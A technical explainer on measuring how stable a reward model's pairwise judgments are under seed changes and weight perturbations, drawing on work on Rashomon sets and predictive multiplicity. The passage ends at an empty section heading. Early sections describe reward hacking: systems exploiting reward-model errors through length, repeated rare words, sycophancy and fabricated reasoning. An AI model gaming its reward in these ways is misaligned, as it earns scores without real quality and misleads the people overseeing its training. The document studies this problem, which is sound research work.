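# Weight-space sensitivity as a test of which judgments a reward model holds

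## What is a reward model's judgment, and when does the model hold it?

A reward model gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. It stands in for a human judge when developers train chatbots and other text-generating systems to produce responses that score well. Like other neural networks, a reward model consists of weights, the numbers (often billions) that training adjusts. Some of its verdicts reverse when developers repeat the training with another seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the data, and some reverse when a researcher alters the finished weights very slightly. Weight-space sensitivity is how readily a verdict reverses under such changes while the model's general performance stays about the same. It matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values, because it might help people decide which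 of a reward model's value judgments to check.

### From pairs of responses to a score

Reward models are part of a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow a user's requests. Next they collect comparisons, in which a person (or another AI system) picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and train a reward model on those choices. Finally, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model to raise its scores. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics. RLHF is still the main method for tasks where no such check exists.

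The reward model usually begins as a language model too. Developers attach a small output layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of a response into a single number, the score. For two responses A and B to the same prompt, the margin, m, is the score of A minus the score of B. The sign of m is the reward model's judgment, which is that A is better if m is positive and that B is better if m is negative. A flip is a change in that sign.

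To connect margins with human choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It gives the probability that a judge prefers A to B as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

Suppose A scores 1.3 and B scores 0.9. The margin is 0.4 and e^(−0.4) is about 0.67, so the reward model's predicted probability that a labeller would pick A is 1/(1 + 0.67), or about 0.60. A margin of zero gives 0.50 and a margin of 4 gives about 0.98.

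Training uses the same formula. For each pair, it reduces a quantity called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's actual choice. In the example, the loss is about 0.51 if the labeller chose A and 0.91 if the labeller chose B, so the choice the model considered less likely changes the weights more. These changes, repeated over tens of thousands of pairs, determine the scores.

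They do not settle them completely. Add 5 to both scores in the example and A has 6.3, B has 5.9, and the margin is still 0.4. The probability, the loss and the judgment all stay as they were. The same holds for any constant C, and C can differ from prompt to prompt:

(score of A + C) − (score of B + C) = score of A − score of B

Two reward models can therefore agree on every judgment and still give very different scores to the same response. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem in *Helping or Herding?* when they combined several reward models into one. A median or minimum across the models is meaningless if each has its own constant, so they added a term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports variances of 3 to 14 in the scores that ten reward models, trained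 on the same 50,000 or so preference pairs, gave to identical responses. That spread is large, but it does not show how often the models would choose different responses. Measuring that requires comparing margins.

The formula also assumes that one number per response can account for people's choices. But people might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that in such cases, with enough data, training finds the closest set of preferences that scores can express, giving more weight to pairs that occur more often. The margin is then a compromise between conflicting comparisons. They also show that scores are easier to learn from limited data when the true margins are large and the comparisons link the responses to one another well. This gives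 some reason to expect judgments to be least settled where responses are close in quality or where the data contain few comparisons of that kind of response, though the theorem is about learning from samples and does not directly address changes to weights.

### How scores steer training

There are two common ways to put the scores to work. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the system returns the one with the highest score, which leaves the language model's own weights alone. In RLHF proper, training changes the language model so as to maximise

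average score − λ × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is a statistical measure of how far the language model's output has drifted and λ sets the price of drifting. The free constant affects neither method. It raises every response to a prompt by the same amount, so the top response stays on top and no way of responding gains on another.

Errors in the margins can lead to reward hacking, in which a system earns high scores through the reward model's mistakes, without a matching gain in real quality. Lambert's examples are long, confident responses that are no more helpful than short ones, and rare words that a system repeats because some quirk of training made them score well. A more recent survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), adds sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and fabricated reasoning. A single wrong judgment does little harm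 in a test set but much more during optimisation, because training pushes the language model towards responses that score too high and away from the kind of text on which people gave their preferences. The penalty on drifting slows this process but doesn't correct the reward model's mistakes.

### Spurious features and underspecification

Many of these mistakes involve a spurious feature, which is a property that correlates with the right answer in the training data but does not make an answer right. The standard example is length. If labellers tended to choose longer responses because these contained more of what they wanted, a reward model can fit their choices fairly well by rewarding length itself.

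Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for such habits in five reward models, most of them near the top of the public rankings. They took school mathematics problems and paired an incorrect answer with either a concise or a wordy version of the correct one. An older model did no better than chance when the two answers were similar in length, but it usually scored the correct answer higher when that answer was wordy. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the bias toward length, showed the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. When the correct answer opened with an admission of doubt, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

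Whether a spurious feature makes a judgment fragile depends on how the model came to use it. The distinction comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), which gave underspecification its present meaning in the field. A training procedure is underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data (examples of the same kind as the training data, set aside for testing) but behave differently on new kinds of input. D'Amour and colleagues compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations, which many solutions satisfy. The data and the test score don't determine which of these models training produces, so the result depends on something arbitrary, such as the random seed. They found signs of this in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing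 and prediction from health records. They didn't study reward models, but Eisenstein and colleagues later extended the idea to them.

A model can also learn a spurious feature because fitting the training data requires it. One network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on ink marks, because doctors had drawn them around lesions they already thought cancerous. The ink carried real information in the training data, so any model that did as well as possible on those data had to use it. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, and they expect it to appear in the same form in every model trained the same way. A reward model that scores longer answers higher because length predicted labellers' choices throughout its data would then do so under every seed. If length and substance were too closely correlated for the data to separate them, one seed might produce a model that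 rewards length and another a model that rewards substance.

### Three ways to change the weights

Retraining with another seed is the most thorough change and takes the most compute. Eisenstein and colleagues varied the seed in both pretraining and reward-model training. At each of three sizes, they trained five language models from scratch, differing only in the seed, and then made five reward models from each, using five more seeds. That gave 25 reward models for each task and size. General performance stayed about the same across seeds. On one set of conversations with an assistant, the 25 largest models averaged 69.2% accuracy on held-out pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Retraining only the last stage takes far less compute, but every copy then inherits whatever the underlying language model learned before it was trained on preferences.

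Adding noise to trained weights needs no retraining. Write θ for the full list of weights, ε for a list of random numbers of the same length from a standard bell curve, and σ for a small positive number. The altered model is

θ′ = θ + σε

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, applied this formula to text-generating models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, using σ = 0.001 for their main measurements. They looked for improved models near the original ones and found many, especially around the larger models. But noise that raised performance on one task tended to lower it on others. They did not test reward models. If the pattern carries over, a noisy copy of a reward model could match the original's overall accuracy while growing worse on, for example, questions of honesty and better on arithmetic. A changed judgment in such a copy would be hard to interpret, so experimenters would need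 to check accuracy by type of prompt as well as overall.

Monte Carlo dropout, the method that takes the least compute, switches off random units of the network while it scores a response. Switching off a unit has the same effect as setting its outgoing weights to zero, so each run uses a slightly different model. The method repeats this many times and records how much the score varies. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to trained reward models, so in this case the evidence comes from reward models themselves.

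Noise, dropout and retraining with a new seed are not interchangeable tests. Noise and dropout test models close to the trained one, while a new seed can lead training to entirely different weights that no small change to the old ones would reach. A judgment might stay the same under every small change to the weights and still flip on retraining, if the first run happened to settle firmly on one of several readings of the data.

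A given change to the weights also does not shift all margins equally. Even if it lowers two margins by 0.5 each, a margin of 0.4 becomes −0.1 and the judgment flips, while a margin of 4 becomes 3.5 and the judgment stays the same. Judgments with small margins are therefore fragile almost by default. Weight-space sensitivity adds information beyond the margins themselves only to the extent that some large margins collapse under changes that leave some small ones intact.

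### What it means to hold a judgment

The proposal is that a reward model holds a judgment to the extent that the judgment survives weight changes that leave general performance intact. "Hold" is a matter of degree and implies no belief or conviction in the model. The reason for this definition is that if the preference data and general competence at the task are enough to produce a judgment, any competent model trained on the same data should make it. Statisticians call the set of all models that perform equally well, within a chosen tolerance, a Rashomon set. If models in this set disagree, something other than the data determined the judgment of the model in use.

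That argument is stronger when a judgment flips than when it stays the same. A flip under a harmless change is decent evidence that the data did not settle the judgment. It is not always evidence of a fault, since some pairs have no better response. Viswanathan and colleagues give the example of a request to name a 2019 Wimbledon winner. Novak Djokovic won the men's singles and Hsieh Su-wei the women's doubles, so both names are correct and a flip between them would do no harm. One leading reward model scored them −1.3 and −8.2. Read as a Bradley-Terry margin, that gap of 6.9 would mean a preference probability of about 0.999, even though the two answers are equally good.

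Stability is not the only possible criterion. Another is that a judgment survives rewording, which *reWordBench* (2025) tests in reward models and *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tests in chatbots. A third is that the judgment follows the value when the style changes, so that an honest answer beats a flattering one whether its tone is blunt or warm. A judgment can meet one criterion and fail another. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a text-generating model on invented documents that asserted false facts. To measure how deeply the model had absorbed these facts, they tested whether it used them in related tasks, whether it kept to them under challenge, and whether its internal states resembled those for true statements. After training on a false law of gravity, the model applied that law to physics problems but could identify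 it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Less outrageous false facts mostly withstood the challenges. The study is a parallel to the proposal rather than a test of it, because it used a text-generating model and did not perturb the weights after training.

Eisenstein and colleagues found direct evidence that reward models trained with different seeds can agree and still be wrong. In the conversation data they used, about 8% of responses were lists, and the share was roughly the same among the responses that labellers preferred and those they rejected. They then trained assistants against each of five reward models with different seeds, and against the average of all five. With three of the five, and with the average, about half of the assistant's responses became lists. All five reward models scored the shift towards lists as an improvement, so comparing them would not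 have marked it as doubtful.

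## How often do equally accurate classifiers disagree about a case?

The reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained with different seeds agreed about lists, but models with the same overall accuracy disagree on many other questions. Researchers have measured this disagreement mostly in classifiers, models that assign each case to a category such as "toxic" or "not toxic". A reward model also puts each pair of responses into one of two categories, so the same definitions apply, but the percentages may differ because they depend on the data, the kind of model and how hard researchers look for other equally accurate models.

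### From rival explanations to rival predictions

Breiman (2001) named the phenomenon the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses to the same crime tell different stories. Suppose an analyst wants to predict some quantity from the best five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and Breiman pointed out that many of the resulting equations usually fit the data within 1% of the best one. Each would lead the analyst to a different conclusion about which variables matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data, with new random starting weights each time, and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

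Breiman worried about explanation because two models can rely on different variables and still give the same answer in every case. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, instead studied predictive multiplicity, where competing models give conflicting predictions for the same case. If one model predicts that a prisoner will reoffend and an equally accurate one predicts the opposite, the prisoner's prediction depends on which model the developers happened to choose.

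Developers may not know that they made a choice. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers on the subject, gives the random seed as an example of an arbitrary decision. Developers have some idea of what a fairness constraint will do before they add it, but they can't predict how choosing seed 42 over seed 1 will change a model. The only way to find out is to train several models and compare them.

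### Three ways to count disagreement

The usual starting point is a reference model, often the one that developers have deployed or intend to deploy. Researchers then choose a tolerance, ε. The Rashomon set contains every model h of the chosen class that satisfies

error rate of h ≤ error rate of the reference + ε

If the reference is wrong on 20% of cases and ε is 0.01, the set contains every model that is wrong on 21% or fewer. Ganesh and colleagues generalise this to require that models match on several criteria, each with its own tolerance. For a reward model, the criteria could include accuracy on each type of prompt.

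In this invented example, four toxicity classifiers with the same accuracy label the same ten comments. All four label comments 1 to 5 correctly.

| Model | Comments 1–5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Correct label* | | toxic | fine | toxic | fine | toxic | |
| Reference | all correct | toxic | fine | toxic | toxic | fine | 80% |
| Model A | all correct | toxic | fine | fine | fine | fine | 80% |
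| Model B | all correct | toxic | toxic | toxic | toxic | toxic | 80% |
| Model C | all correct | fine | toxic | toxic | fine | toxic | 80% |

Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one competing model contradicts the reference. That happens on comments 6 to 10, so ambiguity is 50%.

Discrepancy is the largest share of the reference classifier's predictions that would change if any single competitor replaced it. Replacing it with A or B changes two of the ten predictions, and replacing it with C changes four, so discrepancy is 40%.

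Pairwise disagreement is the share of model pairs that disagree about a case, averaged over all cases. The four models form six pairs. Three pairs disagree on two comments each and three disagree on four, so the average is three comments in ten, or 30%.

The same four models thus yield 50%, 40% and 30%, so a figure means little without the name of the measure. Definitions also vary between authors. For instance, *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) defines ambiguity both with a reference model and without one. The version without a reference counts any case on which two models in the set conflict. The two versions give the same number whenever the reference is in the set, because models that all agree with the reference also agree with one another.

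Accuracy limits how far two models can disagree. When they give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so their disagreements cannot outnumber their combined errors. Marx and colleagues derive from this that

discrepancy ≤ 2 × (error rate of the reference) + ε

In the table, the limit is 2 × 0.2 + 0, or 40%. Model C reaches it because C and the reference make their mistakes on entirely different comments. The limit is higher for reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues' largest models were 69% accurate on the assistant data, so two of them could in principle disagree on about 62% of pairs.

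### Predicting who will reoffend

Marx and colleagues measured ambiguity and discrepancy on eight datasets from the American justice system, most of which record whether people were rearrested. They used linear classifiers, which add up points for features such as age and number of earlier offences, and are simple enough to search thoroughly. For each person, they used an optimisation program to search for the most accurate linear classifier that reversed the reference classifier's prediction. The person counted towards ambiguity if this classifier's error rate was within one percentage point of the reference's.

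Ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53% across the eight datasets. The best known is COMPAS, which the news organisation ProPublica published in 2016. The version that Marx and colleagues used covers 5,380 people, and on it ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. The reference model was wrong about a third of the time, so the upper limit on discrepancy was about 66%. In a related dataset on violent crime, some competing model would reverse the prediction for 72.9% of African Americans, compared with 37.2% of white people. Choosing the fairest competitor did not identify a single model either, because 102 models were within 1% of the best on the fairness criterion too.

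*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) reports a more reassuring result. It studies RisCanvi, a risk tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. Singh and Castillo built a dataset of about 17,500 releases and used it to learn 78 alternative scoring systems with similar accuracy, using a tolerance of 1%. For people released in 2019, two of these systems picked at random gave the same prediction 91% of the time, and all 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of people.

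The points the models gave to each feature varied widely, but the models tended to be wrong about the same people. Shared errors lower disagreement. In the invented table, the four models make eight errors on only five comments. If those errors had fallen on eight different comments, pairwise disagreement would have been 40% instead of 30%. Singh and Castillo prove a general upper limit on disagreement, which is roughly 2e(1 − e) for a large pool of models with average error rate e. Models that are wrong 30% of the time could therefore disagree on up to 42% of cases, while the RisCanvi models disagreed on 9%.

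The two studies' results are closer than the figures of 91% agreement and 44% ambiguity suggest, because the agreement figure describes pairs of models. Ambiguity in the RisCanvi pool was about 30%, which is within the range that Marx and colleagues found. The methods also differed. Marx and colleagues searched for a conflicting model for each person in turn. Singh and Castillo collected models from a search for fairer ones, and they also required that worse indicators never lower a person's risk score. Such requirements exclude many possible competitors, which Singh and Castillo suggest may partly explain the high agreement.

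Classifiers in the RisCanvi pool disagreed most often about people whose scores were close to the cut-off between the two predictions. Distance from the cut-off corresponds to the margin in a reward model, so we would expect this pattern if small margins account for most flips.

### The same answer with a different probability

Counting reversed answers misses differences in estimated risk. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) gives an example of two models that perform almost equally well and make the same yes-or-no prediction for every case. For one case, however, the first model's risk estimate is 9.3% and the second's is 40%. If the cut-off is 50%, both answers are "no", but a doctor deciding whether to order another test might treat the two estimates very differently.

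To capture this, Watson-Daniels and colleagues record the lowest and highest probability that any competing model gives to a case, which they call its viable prediction range. They also add a threshold to the earlier measures, so that ambiguity becomes the share of cases whose probability changes by at least the threshold under some competing model. Discrepancy becomes the largest share that changes by at least that much under any single competing model. With a tolerance of 1% and a threshold of 20 percentage points, ambiguity was 51.4% on COMPAS and 35.3% on a breast cancer dataset.

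On data about sleep apnoea, at least one competing model changed the estimated risk by 20 points or more for 95.8% of patients. Discrepancy, the largest share of patients for whom any single competitor did so, was only 1.2%, because each model changed the estimates for a different small group. A developer who compared the deployed model with just one alternative would have found almost no changes that large.

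When Watson-Daniels and colleagues made the two categories in artificial data overlap more, ambiguity rose from 1% to 21%. Classifiers disagreed most about unusual cases near the boundary between the categories, and less about unusual cases far from it. The nearest equivalent for a reward model would be an uncommon kind of prompt with two responses of similar quality, although the experiments did not include preference data.

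Two reward models that rank every pair of responses the same way could still produce different language models when used for reinforcement learning, which also depends on how far apart the scores are. Best-of-n sampling would pick the same response with either model, because it depends only on which response scores highest.

### What random training does to neural networks

The optimisation methods that suit linear classifiers, which have few weights, do not extend to large networks, so researchers usually train a network many times and compare the results. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks on each of five standard datasets. They varied only the initial weights in some pools, only the order of the data in others, only the pattern of dropout in others, and all three in the rest.

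On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, average accuracy was about 86% and varied by less than a percentage point between networks, yet ambiguity reached about 50%. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, accuracy was about 93% and ambiguity was typically below 20%. Ambiguity can be as high as it was on CIFAR-10 because it counts an image even if only one of 100 networks disagrees, and ten categories allow more ways to disagree than the two options a reward model compares.

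On the three tabular datasets, changing the initial weights usually produced more disagreement than changing the data order or dropout patterns, even though fewer of the resulting networks came within the tolerance. A larger Rashomon set can therefore contain less disagreement than a smaller one. The three sources of randomness differed much less on the image datasets.

Apicella and colleagues also studied networks that gave the same answer to the same case. They used attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction, and compared the most important features across networks. The features often differed, most of all on tabular data when the initial weights had changed. Attribution scores do not establish what caused a prediction, but the result is a reason not to assume that models that agree on an answer reached it in the same way.

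### Toxicity classifiers

Deciding whether a comment is toxic is closer to a value judgment than recognising a shirt is. Developers also build toxicity classifiers much as they build reward models, from a language model and human labels. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) took the most accurate of the widely downloaded classifiers they tested and repeated its final training 40 times, changing only the seed, which set the output layer's initial weights and the order of the examples. Every run used the same underlying language model. The researchers discarded five copies that performed worse than the original by more than a statistical tolerance.

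Across four collections of comments, the remaining 35 models gave conflicting labels to 34.2% of texts, while any two models disagreed on 8.3% of texts on average. Both figures can hold if most conflicts are lopsided. Gomez and colleagues calculate that on a contested text, about 14% of the models, or five of the 35, typically disagreed with the rest. Among 16 retrained copies of a second classifier, 23.9% of texts received conflicting labels and the average pairwise disagreement was 6.9%.

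Part of this disagreement is probably due to unfamiliar texts. The original classifier was right on 83% of texts from the collection used to train it, but on only 58% to 68% of texts from the other three, and lower accuracy leaves more room for disagreement. Still, 28.6% of texts from the familiar collection received conflicting labels. In the first set of models, the rate of conflict was about 35% for anti-LGBTQ speech and about 30% for speech directed at women or men.

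Disagreement among raters, the people who label whether a comment is toxic, does not fully explain these conflicts. Gomez and colleagues tested this on two datasets in which several people had labelled each comment. Conflicts were more common on comments where raters had disagreed, even though the models had not been trained on any record of those disagreements. But models trained with different seeds also conflicted on comments that every rater had labelled the same way.

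Disagreements between raters can centre on a distinction of value. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, a collection of posts that people labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. The line between hateful and offensive accounted for 42.6% of all rater disagreement. Classifiers trained on the majority label were more than 22 percentage points less accurate on disputed posts than on agreed ones, and the gap was 28 points for a version that modelled each rater separately. These results are evidence about errors, since the study compared training methods and not copies that differed only in their seed. Together with the results on retraining, they suggest that judgments are likely to be fragile when they depend on fine distinctions of value. Neither study tested whether a reward model's preferences behave the same way.

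### How the tolerance changes the answer

A larger tolerance admits more models, so for a fixed set of candidates, ambiguity can only rise or stay the same. The same is true of discrepancy if the reference does not change. In practice, the effect sometimes fades quickly. Apicella and colleagues tried ten tolerances between 0.1 and 3 percentage points and found that ambiguity on CIFAR-10 levelled off well before the largest. In the RisCanvi study, average agreement between models stayed high as the tolerance grew from 1% to 5%.

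There is no standard tolerance for differences in accuracy. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) treats the choice as depending on the application. Marx and colleagues argue against setting the tolerance at zero, because a model that is slightly worse on the training data may be better in use. Gomez and colleagues used a confidence interval, so that a small gap that could be due to chance did not disqualify a model. All of these are defensible, but too generous a tolerance lets in models that really are worse, and their disagreements are then little evidence of what the data left undetermined.

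Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that ambiguity and discrepancy changed considerably depending on whether competing models had to match the reference model on training loss or on how well they ranked cases by risk. The choice of performance measure would also matter for reward models, since two models could have the same accuracy on held-out pairs but different losses because one has larger margins.

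### Why a sample of models understates ambiguity

A prediction is ambiguous if any competing model would reverse it, and researchers can rule this out only for the models they have examined. Adding models can therefore raise measured ambiguity but never lower it. In the invented table, leaving out Model A lowers ambiguity from 50% to 40%, because A was the only model to disagree on comment 8. Pairwise disagreement is an average, so a small sample of models can make it too high or too low. Leaving out Model B, for example, raises it from 30% to 33%.

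A simple calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose a fraction q of all training runs would reverse a certain judgment. The chance that n independent runs all agree, and so miss the conflict, is

(1 − q)ⁿ + qⁿ

If q is 0.14, as in the typical split among toxicity classifiers, five models all agree 47% of the time and ten all agree 22% of the time. If q is 0.02, even 35 models all agree about half the time. Retraining a handful of reward models would therefore reveal most of the judgments on which models split almost evenly, but not many of those that flip only occasionally.

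Training more models does not help much if they are all trained the same way. Marx and colleagues tested this on COMPAS by fitting 1,100 linear classifiers with a common statistical method, varying only the strength of the penalties on large weights. Those classifiers gave an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%, compared with 44% and 17% from the thorough search. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) notes that estimates from part of a Rashomon set are underestimates, and that plain sampling may need a very large number of models. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) uses this to compare methods that find competitors without full retraining, treating the sample that reveals more multiplicity as the better approximation.

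*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) reports that small sets of models came close to the ambiguity of a set of about two million decision trees when the models differed in all the important ways, including their training data and settings. For reward models, this is a reason to vary more than the seed of the final training stage.

Even when all the models in a very good sample agree, their answer may be wrong. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Allocation Multiplicity* that biases in the available data can lead every equally good model to rate some qualified people as poor risks. Adding more models of the same kind would repeat the mistake.

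Examining the whole Rashomon set raises a different problem when the models are large neural networks. A sufficiently flexible network could reverse its answer to one case and leave nearly all the others unchanged, with almost no loss of measured accuracy. By the strict definition, almost every case would then be ambiguous. Marx and colleagues avoided this by using linear classifiers, which usually cannot change one person's prediction without changing those of similar people. For a reward model with billions of weights, some competitor almost certainly disagrees, so its existence provides very little information. It is more informative to know how often ordinary retraining produces such a competitor, or how far the weights must move to reach one.

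## How small a change in the weights flips a judgment, and how is it measured?

The margin and the rate at which it changes with each weight are enough for a first estimate of how far the weights must move to flip a judgment.

### The first-order estimate

Let g be the gradient of the margin, a list with one number per weight. Each number is the rate at which the margin changes as that weight increases. Adding a small change δ to the weights then gives

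new margin ≈ m + g·δ

where g·δ means multiplying each entry of g by the matching entry of δ and adding up the results. The formula is a first-order approximation: it treats the margin as a straight slope around the trained weights and ignores any bend.

The judgment flips when g·δ outweighs m. The length of a list of numbers, written ‖g‖, is the square root of the sum of their squares. Among all changes of a given length, the one that points directly along the slope moves the margin most, so

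length of the smallest flipping change ≈ |m| / ‖g‖

Random noise mostly points elsewhere. If every weight receives independent bell-curve noise of scale s, then g·δ also follows a bell curve, with standard deviation s‖g‖. The noise flips the judgment when it moves the margin past zero, which happens with probability

flip probability ≈ Φ(−|m| / (s‖g‖))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Here are two invented judgments with the same margin, under noise of scale 0.01:

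| | Judgment 1 | Judgment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Predicted probability that a labeller agrees | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| ‖g‖ | 20 | 80 |
| Smallest flipping change | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Flip probability | 2% | 31% |

Someone who saw only the scores could not tell these judgments apart, yet the second flips about 14 times as often.

The flip rates depend heavily on the noise level s. At s = 0.001, both judgments flip less than once in a million tries. At s = 0.1, they flip 42% and 48% of the time, which is close to chance. Their order is the same at every noise level because it depends only on |m|/‖g‖, so a ranking of judgments by fragility is more informative than any single flip rate.

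Noise is also a very inefficient way to flip a judgment. In a model with a billion weights, noise of scale 0.01 has a total length of about 316, roughly 16,000 times the smallest change that flips Judgment 1. Yet it flips that judgment only 2% of the time. The bend that the formula ignores may matter over such a distance, so experimenters need to check the formula against noisy copies of the model.

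The gradient of the margin, g, is the gradient of A's score minus the gradient of B's. If the two responses differ by a single word, the gradients mostly cancel and ‖g‖ is small. A margin of 0.1 with ‖g‖ at 2 takes a weight change of size 0.05 to flip, while a margin of 2 with ‖g‖ at 200 takes 0.01. So a slight preference between near-duplicates can be more stable than a strong preference between two very different responses.

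### The estimate in a real reward model

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) derived the same formulas for reward models. They started from a response's advantage, which is its score minus the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, so a wrong sign pushes the language model the wrong way. They measure how far the reward model's weights can move before the sign changes. In a group of two, the advantage is half the margin and its gradient is half of g, so the measure equals |m|/‖g‖.

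Computing the full gradient for every response took too much memory, even for fairly small reward models. Ono and colleagues therefore changed only the output layer, which multiplies the network's internal state at the end of a response, h, by a list of weights. For two responses, the smallest flipping change in that layer is

|m| / ‖h of A − h of B‖

This takes almost no extra computation, because scoring already produces h. But it makes judgments look more stable than they are, because including the other layers can only increase the slope. The true first-order distance is therefore at most the distance calculated this way.

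They tested whether the shortcut was still informative for a reward model with a billion weights, using eight summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts. They made ten copies of the model, each with noise added to all the weights. Summaries with a larger output-layer distance kept the sign of their advantage more often, with a rank correlation of 0.72 (a value of 1 would mean identical order). Part of that correlation must come from the size of the advantage, because the distance formula includes it. The reward model had also learned from a larger reward model's choices instead of people's. The test did not require the noisy copies to stay accurate, so it measured sensitivity to noise in general rather than to changes that preserve performance.

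### Estimates and guarantees

A first-order estimate of the distance can be too large or too small if the slope changes as the weights change. In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, Evans and Tanner (2026) prove two exact or guaranteed results for classifiers.

The first covers a change to a single layer. For one input, the smallest change that produces a chosen new output has a length equal to

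(how far the layer's output must move) / (size of the layer's input)

If we apply this to a reward model's output layer, with the difference between the two internal states as the input, the output must move by |m| to reach zero. This gives the same distance that Ono and colleagues use, and it is exact because the layer is linear. For earlier layers, the theorem assumes that each final output traces back to one state of the layer. But a reward model reduces thousands of internal numbers to one score, so many states lead to the same output, and picking one of them gives only an upper limit on the smallest change.

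The second result allows changes in every layer at once. With length measured as above, any change that flips the judgment must satisfy

length of change ≥ |m| / (√2 × L)

where L, a Lipschitz constant, is the most that the scores can move per unit of change in the weights. If L is 100, no change shorter than 0.0028 can flip Judgment 1, whose first-order distance is 0.02. The guarantee is shorter because L has to cover the steepest slope anywhere in the region, not just the slope at the trained weights. It is also less useful for ranking. If one value of L serves for all pairs, the guarantee orders judgments by margin alone, and Judgments 1 and 2 tie again. Telling them apart would take a separate L for each pair.

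### Moving without losing performance

Equal noise shifts the weights by similar amounts in every direction, but moving in some directions quickly ruins the model's fit to its training data, while moving in others barely affects it. These directions differ in curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises. Moving a distance x in a direction with curvature c raises the loss by about ½cx².

Two judgments can be equally sensitive to noise even when the training data constrain one much more than the other. Suppose two more judgments each have a margin of 0.4 and ‖g‖ of 20, so that a change of 0.02 flips either one, and equal noise of scale 0.01 flips either one 2% of the time. If the gradient of the first points in a direction with curvature 40,000, flipping it raises the total training loss by 8, which makes the labellers' choices about 3,000 times less probable under the altered model.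 If the gradient of the second points in a direction with curvature 400, flipping it raises the loss by 0.08 and makes those choices only 8% less probable.

The Laplace approximation takes this difference into account. It treats the plausible weights as a bell curve centred on the trained ones, wide where the loss is flat and narrow where it is steep. If H is the table of curvatures of the total training loss, the spread of the weights is its inverse, H⁻¹. The margin then has variance gᵀH⁻¹g, which adds up the squared slope in each direction divided by the curvature there, and

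flip probability ≈ Φ(−|m| / √(gᵀH⁻¹g))

In the example, the variances are 400/40,000 = 0.01 and 400/400 = 1. The flip probabilities are 0.003% and 34%.

For the output layer, Ono and colleagues write H out in full:

H = sum over training pairs of p(1 − p)uuᵀ, plus λI

Here u is the difference between the internal states for the two responses in a training pair, and p is the probability the model gives to the labeller's choice. Each pair stiffens the direction in which its two responses differ. A pair with a margin of 0.4 is weighted by 0.24 and a pair with a margin of 4 by 0.018, so close calls constrain the model's weights more than easy ones. The last term adds a constant λ to the stiffness of every direction and represents a prior assumption that the model's weights are small. Directions in which few training pairs differ stay soft, as we would expect from underspecification. The data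 did little to settle judgments that depend on these directions.

This measure's weakness is its dependence on λ. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani and colleagues, 2024) separates the directions in weight space that change the model's output on the training data from those that do not. In the directions that do not, the data add no curvature, so the prior alone sets the spread. If g lies entirely in those directions, the variance is ‖g‖²/λ, and halving λ doubles it. The flip probability therefore depends most on the developer's choice of λ for the kinds of comparison that the training data never covered, which is where people would most want to know it.

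The Laplace approximation and the Rashomon set favour the same directions, but they differ on how far to go. For small changes, the models whose total loss rises by no more than t form an ellipsoid around the trained weights, long where curvature is low. Some model inside it flips the judgment if

m² / (2gᵀH⁻¹g) ≤ t

In the example, even the flip that increases the loss more raises the average loss over 50,000 training pairs by only 0.00016, which a test of held-out accuracy would not detect. A Rashomon set with a tolerance of one percentage point of accuracy may therefore contain reversals that are very improbable under the Laplace approximation, so a report of fragility needs to specify which standard it used.

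### Four ways to estimate fragility

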